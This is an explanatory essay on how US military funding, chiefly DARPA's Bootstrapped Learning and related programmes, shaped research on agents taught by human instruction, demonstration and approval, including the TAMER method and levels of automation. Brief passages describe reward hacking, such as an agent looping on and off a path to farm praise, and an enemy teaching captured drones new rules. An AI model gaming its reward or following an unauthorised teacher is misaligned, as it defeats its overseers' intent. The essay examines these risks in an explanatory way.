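# How defence funding has shaped research on agents that learn from human teammates

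## Military research money and machines that learn from people

Since the 2000s the United States military has been one of the main sponsors of research on machines that learn from people. Its agencies have paid universities and companies to build programs that follow instructions, copy demonstrations or adjust to a trainer's approval, and psychologists to study when people trust such machines. Some of this research overlaps with civilian work on AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what the people responsible for it intend. Commercial chatbots, for instance, learn partly from people's judgements of their answers, and researchers with military grants worked on several earlier methods of training machines on human judgement.

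It is easy to show that the military paid for research but harder to show that the money shaped the ideas, because papers may thank a defence agency in the same words whatever its role. An agency can set the problem, supply the test equipment and stop paying when the machine fails. It can also pay the salary of a doctoral student working on a question that would have interested them anyway.

### Teaching, trusting and overseeing a machine

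People teach machines in much the same ways as they teach each other. In instruction, the teacher tells the learner what to do, as a cook tells a new assistant to salt the water before adding the pasta. In demonstration, the teacher does the task while the learner watches, as when a parent slowly ties a shoelace in front of a child. In evaluative feedback, the teacher signals approval or disapproval of what the learner has just done, as when an owner says "good dog" after a dog sits on command. In preference comparison, the teacher says only which of two things is better, as a patient does when an optician switches between two lenses. The patient can answer without knowing anything about optics. Researchers call it interactive learning when the teaching happens while the machine acts.

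A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and so defines what training pushes an agent to pursue. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number just below 1, the agent tries to maximise r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. A reward function can also encourage behaviour its designer did not want. For example, if a courier firm pays drivers a fixed sum per parcel, they may start throwing parcels over fences to deliver more of them.

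Because good reward functions are hard to write by hand, researchers try to learn them from people. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, much as an observer who sees a delivery driver walk back to try a neighbour's door infers that the driver cares about safe delivery. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with people comparing pieces of behaviour. A model gives each piece a score s, and researchers commonly assume that the odds of a person preferring A to B are e raised to the power s(A) − s(B). Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices fit the real ones, and the scores then serve as the reward for the AI system.

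In military and human-factors research, human-autonomy teaming means people and partly independent machines sharing a task as members of one team. A motorway driver whose car holds its own lane and speed is a modest example. Trust calibration means matching how much a person relies on a machine to how reliable the machine is. Someone who follows the satnav in town but ignores it on farm tracks, having learned that its maps are poor there, has calibrated well. Psychologists have run many experiments with pilots and soldiers to measure how well people do this.

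Oversight covers the ways people watch, correct, stop or approve what an AI system does. A driving instructor's second brake pedal is a form of oversight, and it works whatever the learner is trying to do. Alignment concerns what the system itself is trying to do. A gardener who is asked to get rid of the weeds and concretes the lawn has done what the client said but not what the client meant, which is a failure of alignment. A machine that faithfully pursues a commander's aim is aligned in this sense whether or not the aim is good, which is why the research is so readily dual use, meaning that it can serve both civilian and military purposes.

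### Who pays, and how a programme steers the work

Four agencies appear repeatedly in this history. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which dates from 1958, has no laboratories and runs research programmes that last a few years each. Its programme managers, who typically also serve for a few years, conceive a programme, write the call for proposals and oversee the teams that win awards. The Army Research Laboratory (ARL) employs its own scientists and also funds universities. The Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research mostly give grants to university researchers under broad headings, and professors can often take an idea to a programme officer without waiting for a specific call.

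DARPA's 2021 call *Learning Introspective Control (LINC)* addressed a specific military need. Vehicles, ships and drones that take battle damage, or that soldiers modify in the field, no longer respond as their control software expects. DARPA wanted software that would notice the change, work out new controls and give the operator usable guidance. It offered up to $24 million for the control part of the work, over three phases and 48 months, and excluded research that would mainly bring incremental improvements to existing practice.

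DARPA also designed the test. Every team would start with the same small tracked robot, a type of which the military services had bought more than 2,000. Government engineers would fix a water tank on top, then drain it by remote control and switch off some of the sensors while the team drove the robot over sand, gravel and slopes. Teams would learn the dimensions of the course before practice exercises but not before the test at the end of each phase. The programme could go on to its next phase only after a successful test in month 18. Researchers call this kind of test a go/no-go test, and DARPA's earlier Bootstrapped Learning programme also used them. Even after a success, the government had sole discretion over whether to take up its options for each team's later phases.

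Researchers under such a contract keep a good deal of freedom over method. For LINC, DARPA named some candidate techniques and let the proposers choose, but they had no say in what would count as success. In the first phase's exercises, the measures were the time a robot took to finish and how often it tipped over or failed. DARPA also held that operators lose trust when a system gives them no options, so a later part of the programme was to build displays offering safe actions that fitted the vehicle's current state. This made a psychological hypothesis a design requirement before the research on displays had begun.

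ARL's arrangement is looser and involves more day-to-day contact. *UMD Receives ARL Funding Renewal Focused on AI and Autonomy*, from the University of Maryland Institute for Advanced Computer Studies, describes a five-year agreement between the laboratory and a group of universities, worth almost $68 million if ARL funds every year of it. The agreement supports more than 50 faculty members and 120 students. Its topics include human-machine teaming, explainable AI for the battlefield, and health assessment. Maryland researchers have added their methods to ARL's own software for uncrewed vehicles and tested them alongside ARL staff at a government site near Baltimore. ARL may have considerable influence on the research, but it would exert it through conversations and shared software, which leave less of a record than a published call for proposals.

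### Why university results stay public

Much of this work appears at ordinary scientific conferences because the government classes it as fundamental research. The term comes from National Security Decision Directive 189, which the Reagan administration issued in 1985. Fundamental research covers basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production.

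In the LINC call, DARPA restated the Defence Department's policy of leaving the publication of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. The agency imposes limits when it sees a high likelihood that results would disclose the performance of military systems, or manufacturing technologies, that are unique and critical to defence. The awardee then needs DARPA's permission before publishing anything about the programme. Proposers say whether they think their research is fundamental or restricted, but the government decides. A company may hold a restricted contract while its university subcontractor does fundamental research on the same project.

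Civilian researchers can read and reuse the universities' work in a military programme, so ideas can spread beyond it. The public record is lopsided, though, because it holds more of what the universities did than of what the contractors built with it. The label "fundamental research" also does not show that a project lacked a military purpose. The definition includes applied research and depends on whether scientists normally publish such results, not why the work was funded.

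### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

The question of how much to leave to the machine is older than machine learning, and the Navy paid for one of the best-known answers. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Thomas Sheridan led research on such systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The report's contract number, N00014-77-C-0256, begins with the code of the Office of Naval Research. A Naval Ocean Systems Center report on a manipulator for a free-swimming submersible also named that office as the sponsor of Sheridan's research on supervisory control.

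In supervisory control, a person sets goals, watches and steps in, while a computer handles the detail. Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* describes SUPERMAN, a remote manipulator they built on this principle. The operator did the unpredictable parts of a task and supervised the machine as it carried out the better-defined subtasks.

Sheridan and Verplank set out ten ways of dividing a decision between the two parties. In slightly simplified wording they run as follows.

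| Level | Division of the work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person may ignore |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not take it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
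| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and must tell the person what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it decides that the person should know |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job, and whether to tell the person |

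If a slow or distracted supervisor doesn't respond in time, the machine does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6, even though a human is nominally involved at both levels. From level 7 upwards, the supervisor has no veto and can only learn about the action afterwards, if at all.

A single scale of automation combines who chooses, who acts and who finds out, although these can vary separately. In 2000, Sheridan himself, with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, proposed that designers set a separate level for gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A machine might then sort sensor data with almost no supervision and still need permission to move.

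### What the Pentagon requires of human judgement

The Pentagon has its own rules about this division for weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a version from 2012. It mainly requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons.

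Its categories depend on who selects the target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A human-supervised weapon lets the operator monitor and halt an attack, and a fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. These categories clearly resemble levels 5, 6 and 7, but only roughly. A guided missile that flies to a target the operator chose counts as semi-autonomous, even if nobody can call it back after launch.

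The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 government paper in which officials explained that the right level of judgement varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within one weapon. Judgement does not mean manual control, and a commander can satisfy the rule by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. In a separate note, the Congressional Research Service (2026) stated that the requirement does not mean such systems operate with a human in the loop.

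The Department of Defense requires weapon interfaces to be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its operators intended must break off or request further input. Three senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The department exempts some systems from that review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against incoming materiel. Its deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

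The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. Most research on teachable machines is therefore done without reference to it, and the rules apply only when someone puts the result into a weapon.

These rules are under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) of 5 June ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, noted that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition, and reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved draft legislation to make it more specific. The draft would require means for operators to supervise and stop a system, a fail-safe that restores manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. The House committee's version was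 less detailed and left more to the Pentagon.

In the memorandum, the White House also told agencies to prioritise research on "steerability", defined as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and "controllability", the ability to monitor a system and correct it. Steerability is close to what civilian researchers call alignment, and controllability is close to what they call oversight. This overlap makes it likely that defence agencies will keep funding such work, but it is unclear whose formulation of the problem researchers will adopt.

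### Does the money change the science?

Historians of physics argued over the same issue a generation ago. Paul Forman's *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) examined American physics from 1940 to 1960, when military agencies paid for a large part of it. Forman held that the money changed the discipline's direction as well as its size. Physicists turned towards techniques and devices that suited the services, such as the atomic clock and the maser (the microwave forerunner of the laser). They believed they were using the military's money for their own ends, but Forman thought this independence was largely an illusion. Such a shift can occur without orders when researchers learn which proposals succeed and train their students on the resulting equipment.

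In *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990), Daniel Kevles replied by accepting that physics and national security had become closely entwined, but he objected to the idea that the military had drawn physics away from its proper path. Calling the physics of the 1950s distorted, he argued, requires an undistorted physics to compare it with, and none exists, because physics is what physicists do in a given time and place, under some patron. Military patrons had also supported research on nuclei and elementary particles that promised no particular weapon.

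Kevles's objection is strong against claims of distortion, but it has less force against the more modest claim that scientists studied one thing and neglected another because of who was paying. Naomi Oreskes pursued a claim of this kind in *Science on a Mission* (2021), her history of American oceanography under Navy sponsorship. The Navy needed to know how sound travels under water and what the sea floor looks like, and she found that its money and vessels made possible discoveries such as the hot springs of the deep ocean. She also found neglect, above all of the ocean as a habitat, and secrecy that kept useful data from scientists who lacked clearance. Her evidence includes disputes in which oceanographers of the time said what they would rather have been doing. These disputes supply some of the comparison that Kevles found missing, because the alternative comes from the scientists themselves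 and not from a historian's idea of how science would naturally have developed.

Research on teachable machines allows another comparison, because companies and civilian funders have supported work on related problems. If researchers without military money arrived at the same method, that weakens the claim that the method depended on the military. The comparison is only partial, because the groups read one another's papers, hire one another's students and often hold several kinds of grant at once.

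### Evidence of payment and evidence of influence

Most claims of military influence on AI research start from the acknowledgements at the end of a paper, where authors list their grants because the terms usually require it. An acknowledgement is good evidence that an agency paid for some of the work, but it does not show whether the agency suggested the problem, approved a plan that the researchers already had, or paid for one author's summer while a different grant covered the rest. A paper that lists four sponsors can hardly have taken its direction from all of them. Influence can also go unacknowledged, for example when a researcher with no military grant adopts a test that a military programme made standard.

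A stronger case needs evidence from before the results, starting with what the sponsor asked for and when. A call for proposals that describes the problem in detail and predates the research is much stronger evidence than a grant under a broad heading. The case also needs to cover what the researchers built and measured, since a sponsor may ask for a machine that soldiers can teach and receive a program that learns a simple game from students. Finally, it needs to show what civilian alignment work took up. A passing citation is weak evidence of that. Reuse of an algorithm, a data set or a way of measuring is better evidence, as is a researcher who takes a method from a military project to a company's laboratory.

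The Navy funded Sheridan and Verplank's report, and its interests are visible in the subject matter. The 188 pages deal with submersibles, manipulator arms and underwater search. Yet the report's ten levels of automation don't mention the sea. They describe any decision that a person shares with a computer, so engineers could also apply them to cockpits and power stations. The contract explains why two MIT researchers were thinking about undersea robots in 1977, but it doesn't show that the Navy asked for a general theory of who should decide.

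## Bootstrapped Learning: DARPA's plan for machines that soldiers could teach

Dan Oblinger, the manager of DARPA's Bootstrapped Learning programme, set out what the agency wanted in *Bootstrapped Learning* (2006), a set of slides he prepared a few months before it expected to publish its call for proposals. He argued that programmers of military software cannot foresee every contingency, and that missions and enemy tactics change faster than the software is usually updated. He concluded that soldiers should be able to train any military hardware in the field, as long as it had a processor, sensors and actuators (the parts that let a machine move or act).

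Drones were an obvious use for machines that soldiers could teach. In Nextgov's *DARPA leads new AI research*, Roger Mailler, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, explained that when mission requirements changed, the drones had to be shipped back to base, reprogrammed and tested for months. By the time they returned, the requirements might have changed again. Mailler wanted people who understood flying to teach the drones directly, without having to know how to program.

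### Teaching a drone to photograph trucks

Oblinger's main example is an intelligence officer who suspects that someone is moving bomb materials into the green zone, the fortified government district of Baghdad, by transferring them from truck to truck. The officer's drones are busy with other work, but the officer wants them to report any transfer they happen to pass. The officer tells them that a transfer occurs when trucks park with their rears near each other, then points out one pair whose rears are near and one whose rears are not. To show them what to do next, the officer demonstrates how to take a good picture of the inside of a truck.

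The drones then find many trucks in parking lots. The officer adds that there must also be people nearby. The drones may spend no more than 5% of their time on the whole task, and they adjust how readily they investigate to stay within that limit.

The officer's first definition covered the cases the officer had in mind, but it also covered many innocent trucks in parking lots, so a drone that followed it exactly would do the wrong thing. That would be an alignment failure. Oblinger's remedy was for the teacher to notice the mistake and give another lesson.

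### The electronic student and its ladder of lessons

The programme was to produce an "electronic student", a general program that could learn new tasks without anyone rewriting its code. Oblinger contrasted this student with ordinary machine learning, which people mostly use to build a model when they know some but not all of what matters. The electronic student would instead learn abilities its teacher already had.

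It would do so through "natural instruction", his term for the ways people teach each other, including instruction, demonstration, explained examples and corrections. Each learning algorithm would specialise in a teaching method rather than a subject, so one that learned from examples of parked trucks should also be able to learn from examples of faulty valves.

Oblinger called a course a "ladder" because each lesson uses what the student learned in earlier ones. The ladder for truck transfers had eight lessons. The student first learned how long each step of a flight takes and what a waypoint is. It then learned about the rear of a truck and about transfers, followed by a flight path for photographing a transfer and examples of good pictures. In the last lesson, it learned to line up its hovering position with the direction a truck was facing.

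The word "rear" illustrates how one rung helps the next. The student does not know the word when the officer first uses it, but it can parse the sentence as near(rear(t₁), rear(t₂)), where t₁ and t₂ are the two trucks. It can infer that a rear is something trucks have and, since "near" relates places, that it is a point in space. The examples on the next rung only have to show which point, and from them the student learns a formula that places it behind the truck's centre. It can then learn a usable definition of a transfer, in which both trucks are parked and their rears are less than 10 feet apart.

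The student would store all of this in a shared formal language, the "interlingua", with separate forms for vocabulary, logical rules and procedures. Because every algorithm would read and write this language, one that learned from demonstrations could use a concept that another had learned from examples. Oblinger expected this approach to greatly reduce the searching needed. A program looking for the complete truck-watching behaviour in raw data would have far too many possibilities to search. The ladder divides that search into small ones, and the teacher's words and gestures narrow each of them.

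An obvious way to cheat was to build a good truck-spotting program and present it as a general learner. DARPA planned to prevent this by dividing the work. A red team would write the ladders, and blue teams would write the student's learning algorithms. Some ladders would stay hidden until the test, so the blue teams could not tailor their algorithms to the subject. Oblinger's suggested subjects ranged from a strategy game to floor plans and the diagnosis of failures at a nuclear power plant. He left perception out of the programme, so the drones would fly in a simulated city and a simulator would replace their vision.

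### Scoring the machine against people

Human volunteers were to take the same courses at a computer and sit the same tests. Oblinger thought 20 to 40 of them would be enough for the comparison to reach 95% confidence. Everyone would attempt the problems on the top rung twice, once with no instruction and once after the whole ladder. If H₀ and H₁ are the people's average scores before and after, and M₀ and M₁ are the machine's, the first half of the metric is

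p = 100 × (M₁ − M₀) / (H₁ − H₀)

The second half, s, was the percentage of rungs that the machine learned for itself. A machine that failed a rung could look up the answer and continue, so that one early failure would not make it fail every rung above. Each rung skipped this way lowered s.

In an invented example, people score 20 before the course and 70 after it, while the machine goes from 10 to 40. The people gained 50 points and the machine 30, so p is 60%. If the machine learned eight of the ten rungs and looked up the other two, s is 80%. To pass a go/no-go test, the machine had to beat a point that DARPA set on a graph of p against s. If a machine took several ladders, only its lowest result counted. A machine with a p of 60% on drones, 55% on floor plans and 10% on the strategy game would get 10%.

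This is a demanding test of generality, but it is less informative about how well the machine performs or whether its teacher would approve of its behaviour. Because p measures improvement, a machine that rose from 0 to 50 in the invented example would reach 100% while still performing well below the people. Performance is whatever the top rung's scoring rule counts, such as the number of cities a player has built after 50 turns, so a machine could do something its teacher would have forbidden without losing a point, unless the rule penalised it.

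### What the researchers built

SRI won a $10 million contract to lead the 15-month first phase, Nextgov reported. Mailler thought a system fit for field use might follow within ten years. Researchers later named the student MABLE, the Modular Architecture for Bootstrap Learning Experiments. It combined several learning programs, each for a different kind of instruction.

The best public results concern one of these programs, WILL, which learned from examples and hints. *Learning from Human Teachers*, a 2010 workshop paper by Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues, explains how it used inductive logic programming, a technique that looks for a logical rule that covers the positive examples and excludes the negative ones, usually by adding one condition at a time. With n possible conditions, the search can grow as fast as n! (the product of all the whole numbers up to n), which is more than 3.6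 million for ten conditions. If the teacher mentions three of the four conditions in the correct rule, WILL favours those, so it has much less to search and can learn the rule from very few examples.

WILL learned more than 50 lessons in three domains: drone reconnaissance, the movement of armoured platoons, and faults in the space station's thermal control system. Researchers at other institutions wrote the lessons, and WILL earned a near-perfect grade without being retuned between lessons. This is good evidence that one program could learn from examples in quite different subjects. However, the grade came from test questions on each lesson, which is a different measure from the programme's comparison with people.

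The teaching was also less natural than the officer's. To explain that a scene should contain exactly one stopped truck, the teacher sent WILL a coded statement that the length of a certain list should be 1. Beal, Robertson and Laddaga (2009) noted in *Curricula and Metrics to Investigate Human-Like Learning* that the programme had restricted the student's exchanges with its instructor and surroundings to symbolic messages in a formal language. This was a reasonable way to study learning separately from speech and vision, but it meant that a soldier could not have walked up to the resulting system and taught it.

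### How people teach when they think the student is capable

Other researchers on the programme studied how people teach. Kaochar, Torres Peralta and colleagues (2011), in *Human Natural Instruction of a Simulated Electronic Student*, wanted to watch people teach a capable machine by any method they liked, but no such machine existed yet. In an earlier study, teachers who noticed MABLE's limits soon gave it instructions closer to program code. The Arizona team therefore had a hidden person play the machine, a set-up called a Wizard of Oz study.

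In the first pilot, six people typed freely to a character in a virtual world and taught it to build a wall of blocks that would hide it from an observer. They mixed definitions, step-by-step orders, demonstrations and praise, and rarely marked where a procedure began or ended. Some used "block", "box" and "cube" for the same object. A program designed for one kind of lesson at a time, in consistent vocabulary, would struggle to learn from this.

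Five people then taught a small wheeled robot to find "treasure" among coloured blocks. The robot could not reply to two of them, who mostly walked it through the task one step at a time. The other three received stock answers such as "I didn't understand", and they asked more questions and ran small tests of what the robot had learned. The groups are far too small to support a firm conclusion, but the difference is relevant to oversight because a teacher who gets no answers has less reason to check what the machine has learned.

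In the main study, 12 people taught a simulated drone to identify cargo boats and take radiation readings from them. They could demonstrate procedures, label examples on a map, or give feedback of up to three happy or frowning faces. They used demonstrations and examples evenly throughout the session. They used feedback least and mostly late, with 7.5% of it in the first phase, 30% in the second and 62.5% in the third. Kaochar and colleagues concluded that feedback was most useful for refining behaviour that the student had already learned by other means. Although the student was actually a person, only seven of the 12 felt that they had communicated successfully.

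Developers of commercial chatbots follow a similar order. They usually train a model on text and demonstrations, then refine it with people's judgements. There is no sign that they took the idea from this study.

### The missing final score

DARPA's budget requests briefly describe what the programme achieved. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2008) lists the first milestones as an interface that separated the student from its subjects, followed by a prototype that could learn at least three related lessons. By the time of DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010), a single system could take instruction in three domains, and the agency planned to establish "incontrovertible system generality" with a surprise domain that the developers would know nothing about in advance.

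DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) reported that the surprise test had established the system's generality, but it gave no scores. It listed $7.65 million for the programme in fiscal 2010 and nothing afterwards. With the sums in the earlier requests, the total is nearly $29 million over four years.

No final evaluation in terms of p and s appears to be public. The surprise domain fairly tested what Oblinger's design was meant to ensure, and the agency's report of success deserves some weight. Without the scores, though, outsiders cannot tell whether the student learned nearly as much as a person would or only a small fraction of that.

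DARPA had also described a more ambitious goal in the 2008 request. It wrote that military systems would need to understand why they were doing something and when it "may no longer be appropriate", and to reflect on their own ability in light of their operator's intent. This is close to what alignment researchers want, but none of the achievements in the three requests tested whether a system could do it.

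### What the capable teacher leaves out

Oblinger's student assumed that its teacher had all the relevant abilities. *ILP for Bootstrapped Learning* (Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues, 2009) called the presence of a helpful teacher the programme's key assumption, and WILL used this assumption in several ways. If a teacher pointed to three blocks and said they formed a stack, WILL treated the other combinations of blocks in the scene as probably not stacks, because a helpful teacher would be unlikely to leave out other stacks. It also expected the right rule, or its opposite, to be simple to state. These assumptions let it learn from a handful of examples, where other programs need thousands.

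They also make the student depend heavily on the quality of the lesson. WILL's learned plan for stacking three blocks failed if one of them already had something on top, because the teacher had not shown WILL that case. In the 2010 paper, Natarajan and colleagues acknowledged that a malicious or incompetent teacher would make WILL's search harder, and assumed the teacher had useful things to say. Beal and colleagues listed ambiguous and plainly incorrect teaching among the open problems. They planned a public competition in which the same lesson would come in versions from very terse to excessively detailed. They chose ambiguity for the first contest and left incorrect teachers for later.

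A competent teacher may still lack the authority to teach. In his slides, Oblinger describes an officer who trains the unit's own drones, and he takes the officer's authority for granted. But two officers could teach the same drones conflicting rules, or an enemy could capture a control station and teach them something new. A student that treats every lesson as correct has no basis for refusing one or for asking a commander. The next unit to use the drones would also need to find out what earlier teachers had taught them, and perhaps undo it. WILL offered a small part of a solution, because it stored what it learned as logical rules that a teacher could inspect and correct.

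The delay that Mailler described included months of tests before a reprogrammed drone went back into service. Field training would save much of that time, but partly by leaving the checks to the person who had just given the lesson. A quick test can confirm that the drone has learned to look for trucks parked back to back with people nearby, but not that this is a good way to find bombers or that the drone will leave a delivery depot alone.

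### Integrated Learning, CALO and Siri

DARPA ran a sister programme, Integrated Learning, for machines that would learn by watching experts do their ordinary work. Like Bootstrapped Learning, it relied on a teacher who knew the right way to do the job. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported contracts of $21 million for Lockheed Martin and $24 million for BBN Technologies to develop software that could learn a process from a single example. DARPA said that by 2008 systems had learned to plan medical evacuations and the use of airspace from one demonstration by an expert. The agency tested them first against human novices and later against experts, but did not include the results in its budget requests.

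Bootstrapped Learning has had a modest direct influence on civilian alignment research. The programme partly paid for TAMER, a method of training an agent by approval and disapproval. Oblinger had hoped the ladders would become a standard test for teachable machines, as a collection of data sets at Irvine, California, had become for machine learning in the 1980s, but they never did.

CALO, which DARPA funded under its Personalized Assistant that Learns programme, had a much more visible civilian result. SRI led the project from 2003 to 2008, with more than 300 researchers from 25 institutions, and named it after a Latin word for a soldier's servant. In fiscal 2007 alone, DARPA spent $39 million on the parent programme, more than it spent on Bootstrapped Learning in four years. CALO was an office assistant that organised email, prepared documents and followed meetings, and its user could teach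 it new procedures. Evaluators tested it every year with 153 questions, mostly about its user's working life, and separated what it had learned on the job from what its developers had built in.

The Army put some of the technology into a command system that it used in Iraq in 2010. By then SRI had also spun off a company, Siri, to sell a consumer assistant. One of its founders, Adam Cheyer, had worked on CALO. Apple bought Siri in 2010 and added the assistant to the iPhone the following year. Users could ask it to set an alarm or send a message, but they could not teach it a new procedure.

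## TAMER: training an agent by approval and disapproval

Of the methods that Bootstrapped Learning helped fund, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) is the most closely connected to how companies now train chatbots. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presented it as a way for anyone who understands a task to train an agent by pressing one key to approve and another to disapprove. Bradley Knox was then a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, where Peter Stone was a professor of computer science.

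Reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of attempts, and outside a simulator bad attempts can do harm. Knox and Stone gave the example of a self-driving car, which should not have to learn by hitting barriers and endangering pedestrians. A person who knows the task could spare the agent many bad attempts, but most people can't write the necessary program, and some machines are too hard for them to control well enough to demonstrate the task. Judging an agent's behaviour takes less skill, since someone who can't fly a helicopter can still see that one is drifting towards a tree.

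### A model of the trainer's approval

At each step, the agent is in a state s and chooses an action a. In Tetris, the state is the board with its falling piece, and an action is a final resting place for that piece. TAMER assumes that the trainer has a function H(s, a), which gives the feedback for taking action a in state s. The agent has no access to H, so it learns an estimate, Ĥ, from the trainer's key presses. It then takes the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a).

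Whenever the trainer presses a key, the program compares the feedback with Ĥ's prediction and adjusts Ĥ to reduce the error. It changes nothing when the trainer does nothing, because the trainer may be distracted or have left satisfied. Ĥ also covers situations the agent has not met. If the trainer approves of a piece that fills a gap, Ĥ rises for similar placements on other boards. The agent can still use what it has learned once the trainer is gone.

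Earlier researchers had mostly treated people's signals as ordinary rewards in reinforcement learning. An ordinary agent gives some weight to later rewards, but TAMER ignores them, which UT Austin's project page describes as a discount factor γ of 0. Knox and Stone reasoned that the trainer has already considered the consequences. A good Tetris player disapproves as soon as a piece covers a hole, knowing the trouble it will cause ten pieces later, so the agent doesn't have to learn this for itself.

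Setting γ to 0 also prevents an exploit. Suppose a trainer praises a robot dog each time it steps onto the path home. An agent that adds up future praise could earn more by repeatedly stepping off the path and back on than by going home. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which such loops led to unintended behaviour. A TAMER agent doesn't count future praise, so it has no reason to leave the path to earn more later.

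The drawback is that the agent depends entirely on the trainer's foresight. It will repeat an action whose bad effects the trainer failed to anticipate. Knox and Stone left for later work those tasks in which the trainer cannot see some of the behaviour or its results take a long time to appear. Knox's later doctoral research included an agent that learned successfully from human feedback with γ close to 1.

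TAMER agents also don't try actions at random. If the trainer keeps disapproving of an action, the agent's estimate of the trainer's approval for it eventually falls below that for another action, and the agent tries that one instead. This works well when the trainer knows what good behaviour looks like, but the agent may not find a better action that the trainer has never thought of.

### Working out which action the trainer meant

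In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece a second, so trainers could respond to each placement. In Mountain Car, the other test, a simulated car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to drive it straight out, and it must roll back and forth to build up speed. The agent chose an action about every 0.15 seconds, so by the time a trainer reacted to one action, the agent had already taken others.

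Knox and Stone divided the feedback among recent steps according to the chance that the trainer was reacting to each of them. Let f(x) be the probability density of a delay of x seconds between an action and the key press. For a step that began t₁ seconds before the press and ended t₂ seconds before it, the weight is

c = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from t₂ to t₁

For Mountain Car, they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely and that no other delay occurred. The window is 0.4 seconds wide and the total probability must be 1, so the density is 1/0.4, or 2.5 per second. A 0.15-second step wholly inside the window gets a weight of 0.15 × 2.5 = 0.375. If the current step began 0.10 seconds before the press, the four steps before it share the credit as follows.

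| Step, in seconds before the key press | Time inside the window | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 to 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| 0.40 to 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.125 |

The program uses the same weights to predict the feedback. Suppose Ĥ for these four steps, from newest to oldest, was 0.2, 0.4, 0 and 0.8. The combined prediction is 0.125 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0 + 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.275. If the trainer's approval counts as 1, the error is 0.725, and the program raises its estimates, mostly for the two middle steps. Some of the credit will go to actions the trainer did not mean to approve, but over many key presses the intended actions should receive more of it.

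### The Tetris and Mountain Car trainers

Nine people trained Tetris agents and 19 trained Mountain Car agents. At least a quarter of each group could not program. Knox and Stone told them to aim for the highest score in the game, but told them nothing about how the agent learned. The agent never received the score.

The Tetris results come from the third agent each person trained, after two for practice. By their third game, these agents were clearing an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that learned from the game's own score.

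| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Best average | Games needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy policy search | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The last two methods search among complete ways of playing and keep the ones that score best. They learned nothing useful in their first hundred games or more, but the better of them eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines as TAMER. Most of the human trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could improve the agent any further. TAMER was very good at passing on what a person knew about Tetris, but a long search could find much better ways to play.

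In Mountain Car, TAMER agents were compared with two versions of Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, one tuned to do well over three attempts and the other over 20. The average TAMER agent beat the three-attempt version throughout. It beat the 20-attempt version for the first five attempts, after which the two were about level. Agents with the five best trainers stayed ahead of both versions, while those with the five worst fell somewhat behind the 20-attempt version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the 15 who had one.

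These results support the claim that ordinary people can teach a simple agent quickly. They are a limited test of alignment because the trainers were told to aim for a high score. Knox and Stone measured the score but did not ask the trainers whether the agent behaved as they wished.

### What DARPA paid for

Knox and Stone thanked the National Science Foundation, which had given Knox a graduate research fellowship, and DARPA's Bootstrapped Learning programme for their support. The timing is consistent with DARPA's influence, since Oblinger had described teachable machines for soldiers three years earlier. The aim of letting people who can't program train agents is also very close to DARPA's. Researchers on the programme studied feedback as one kind of teaching.

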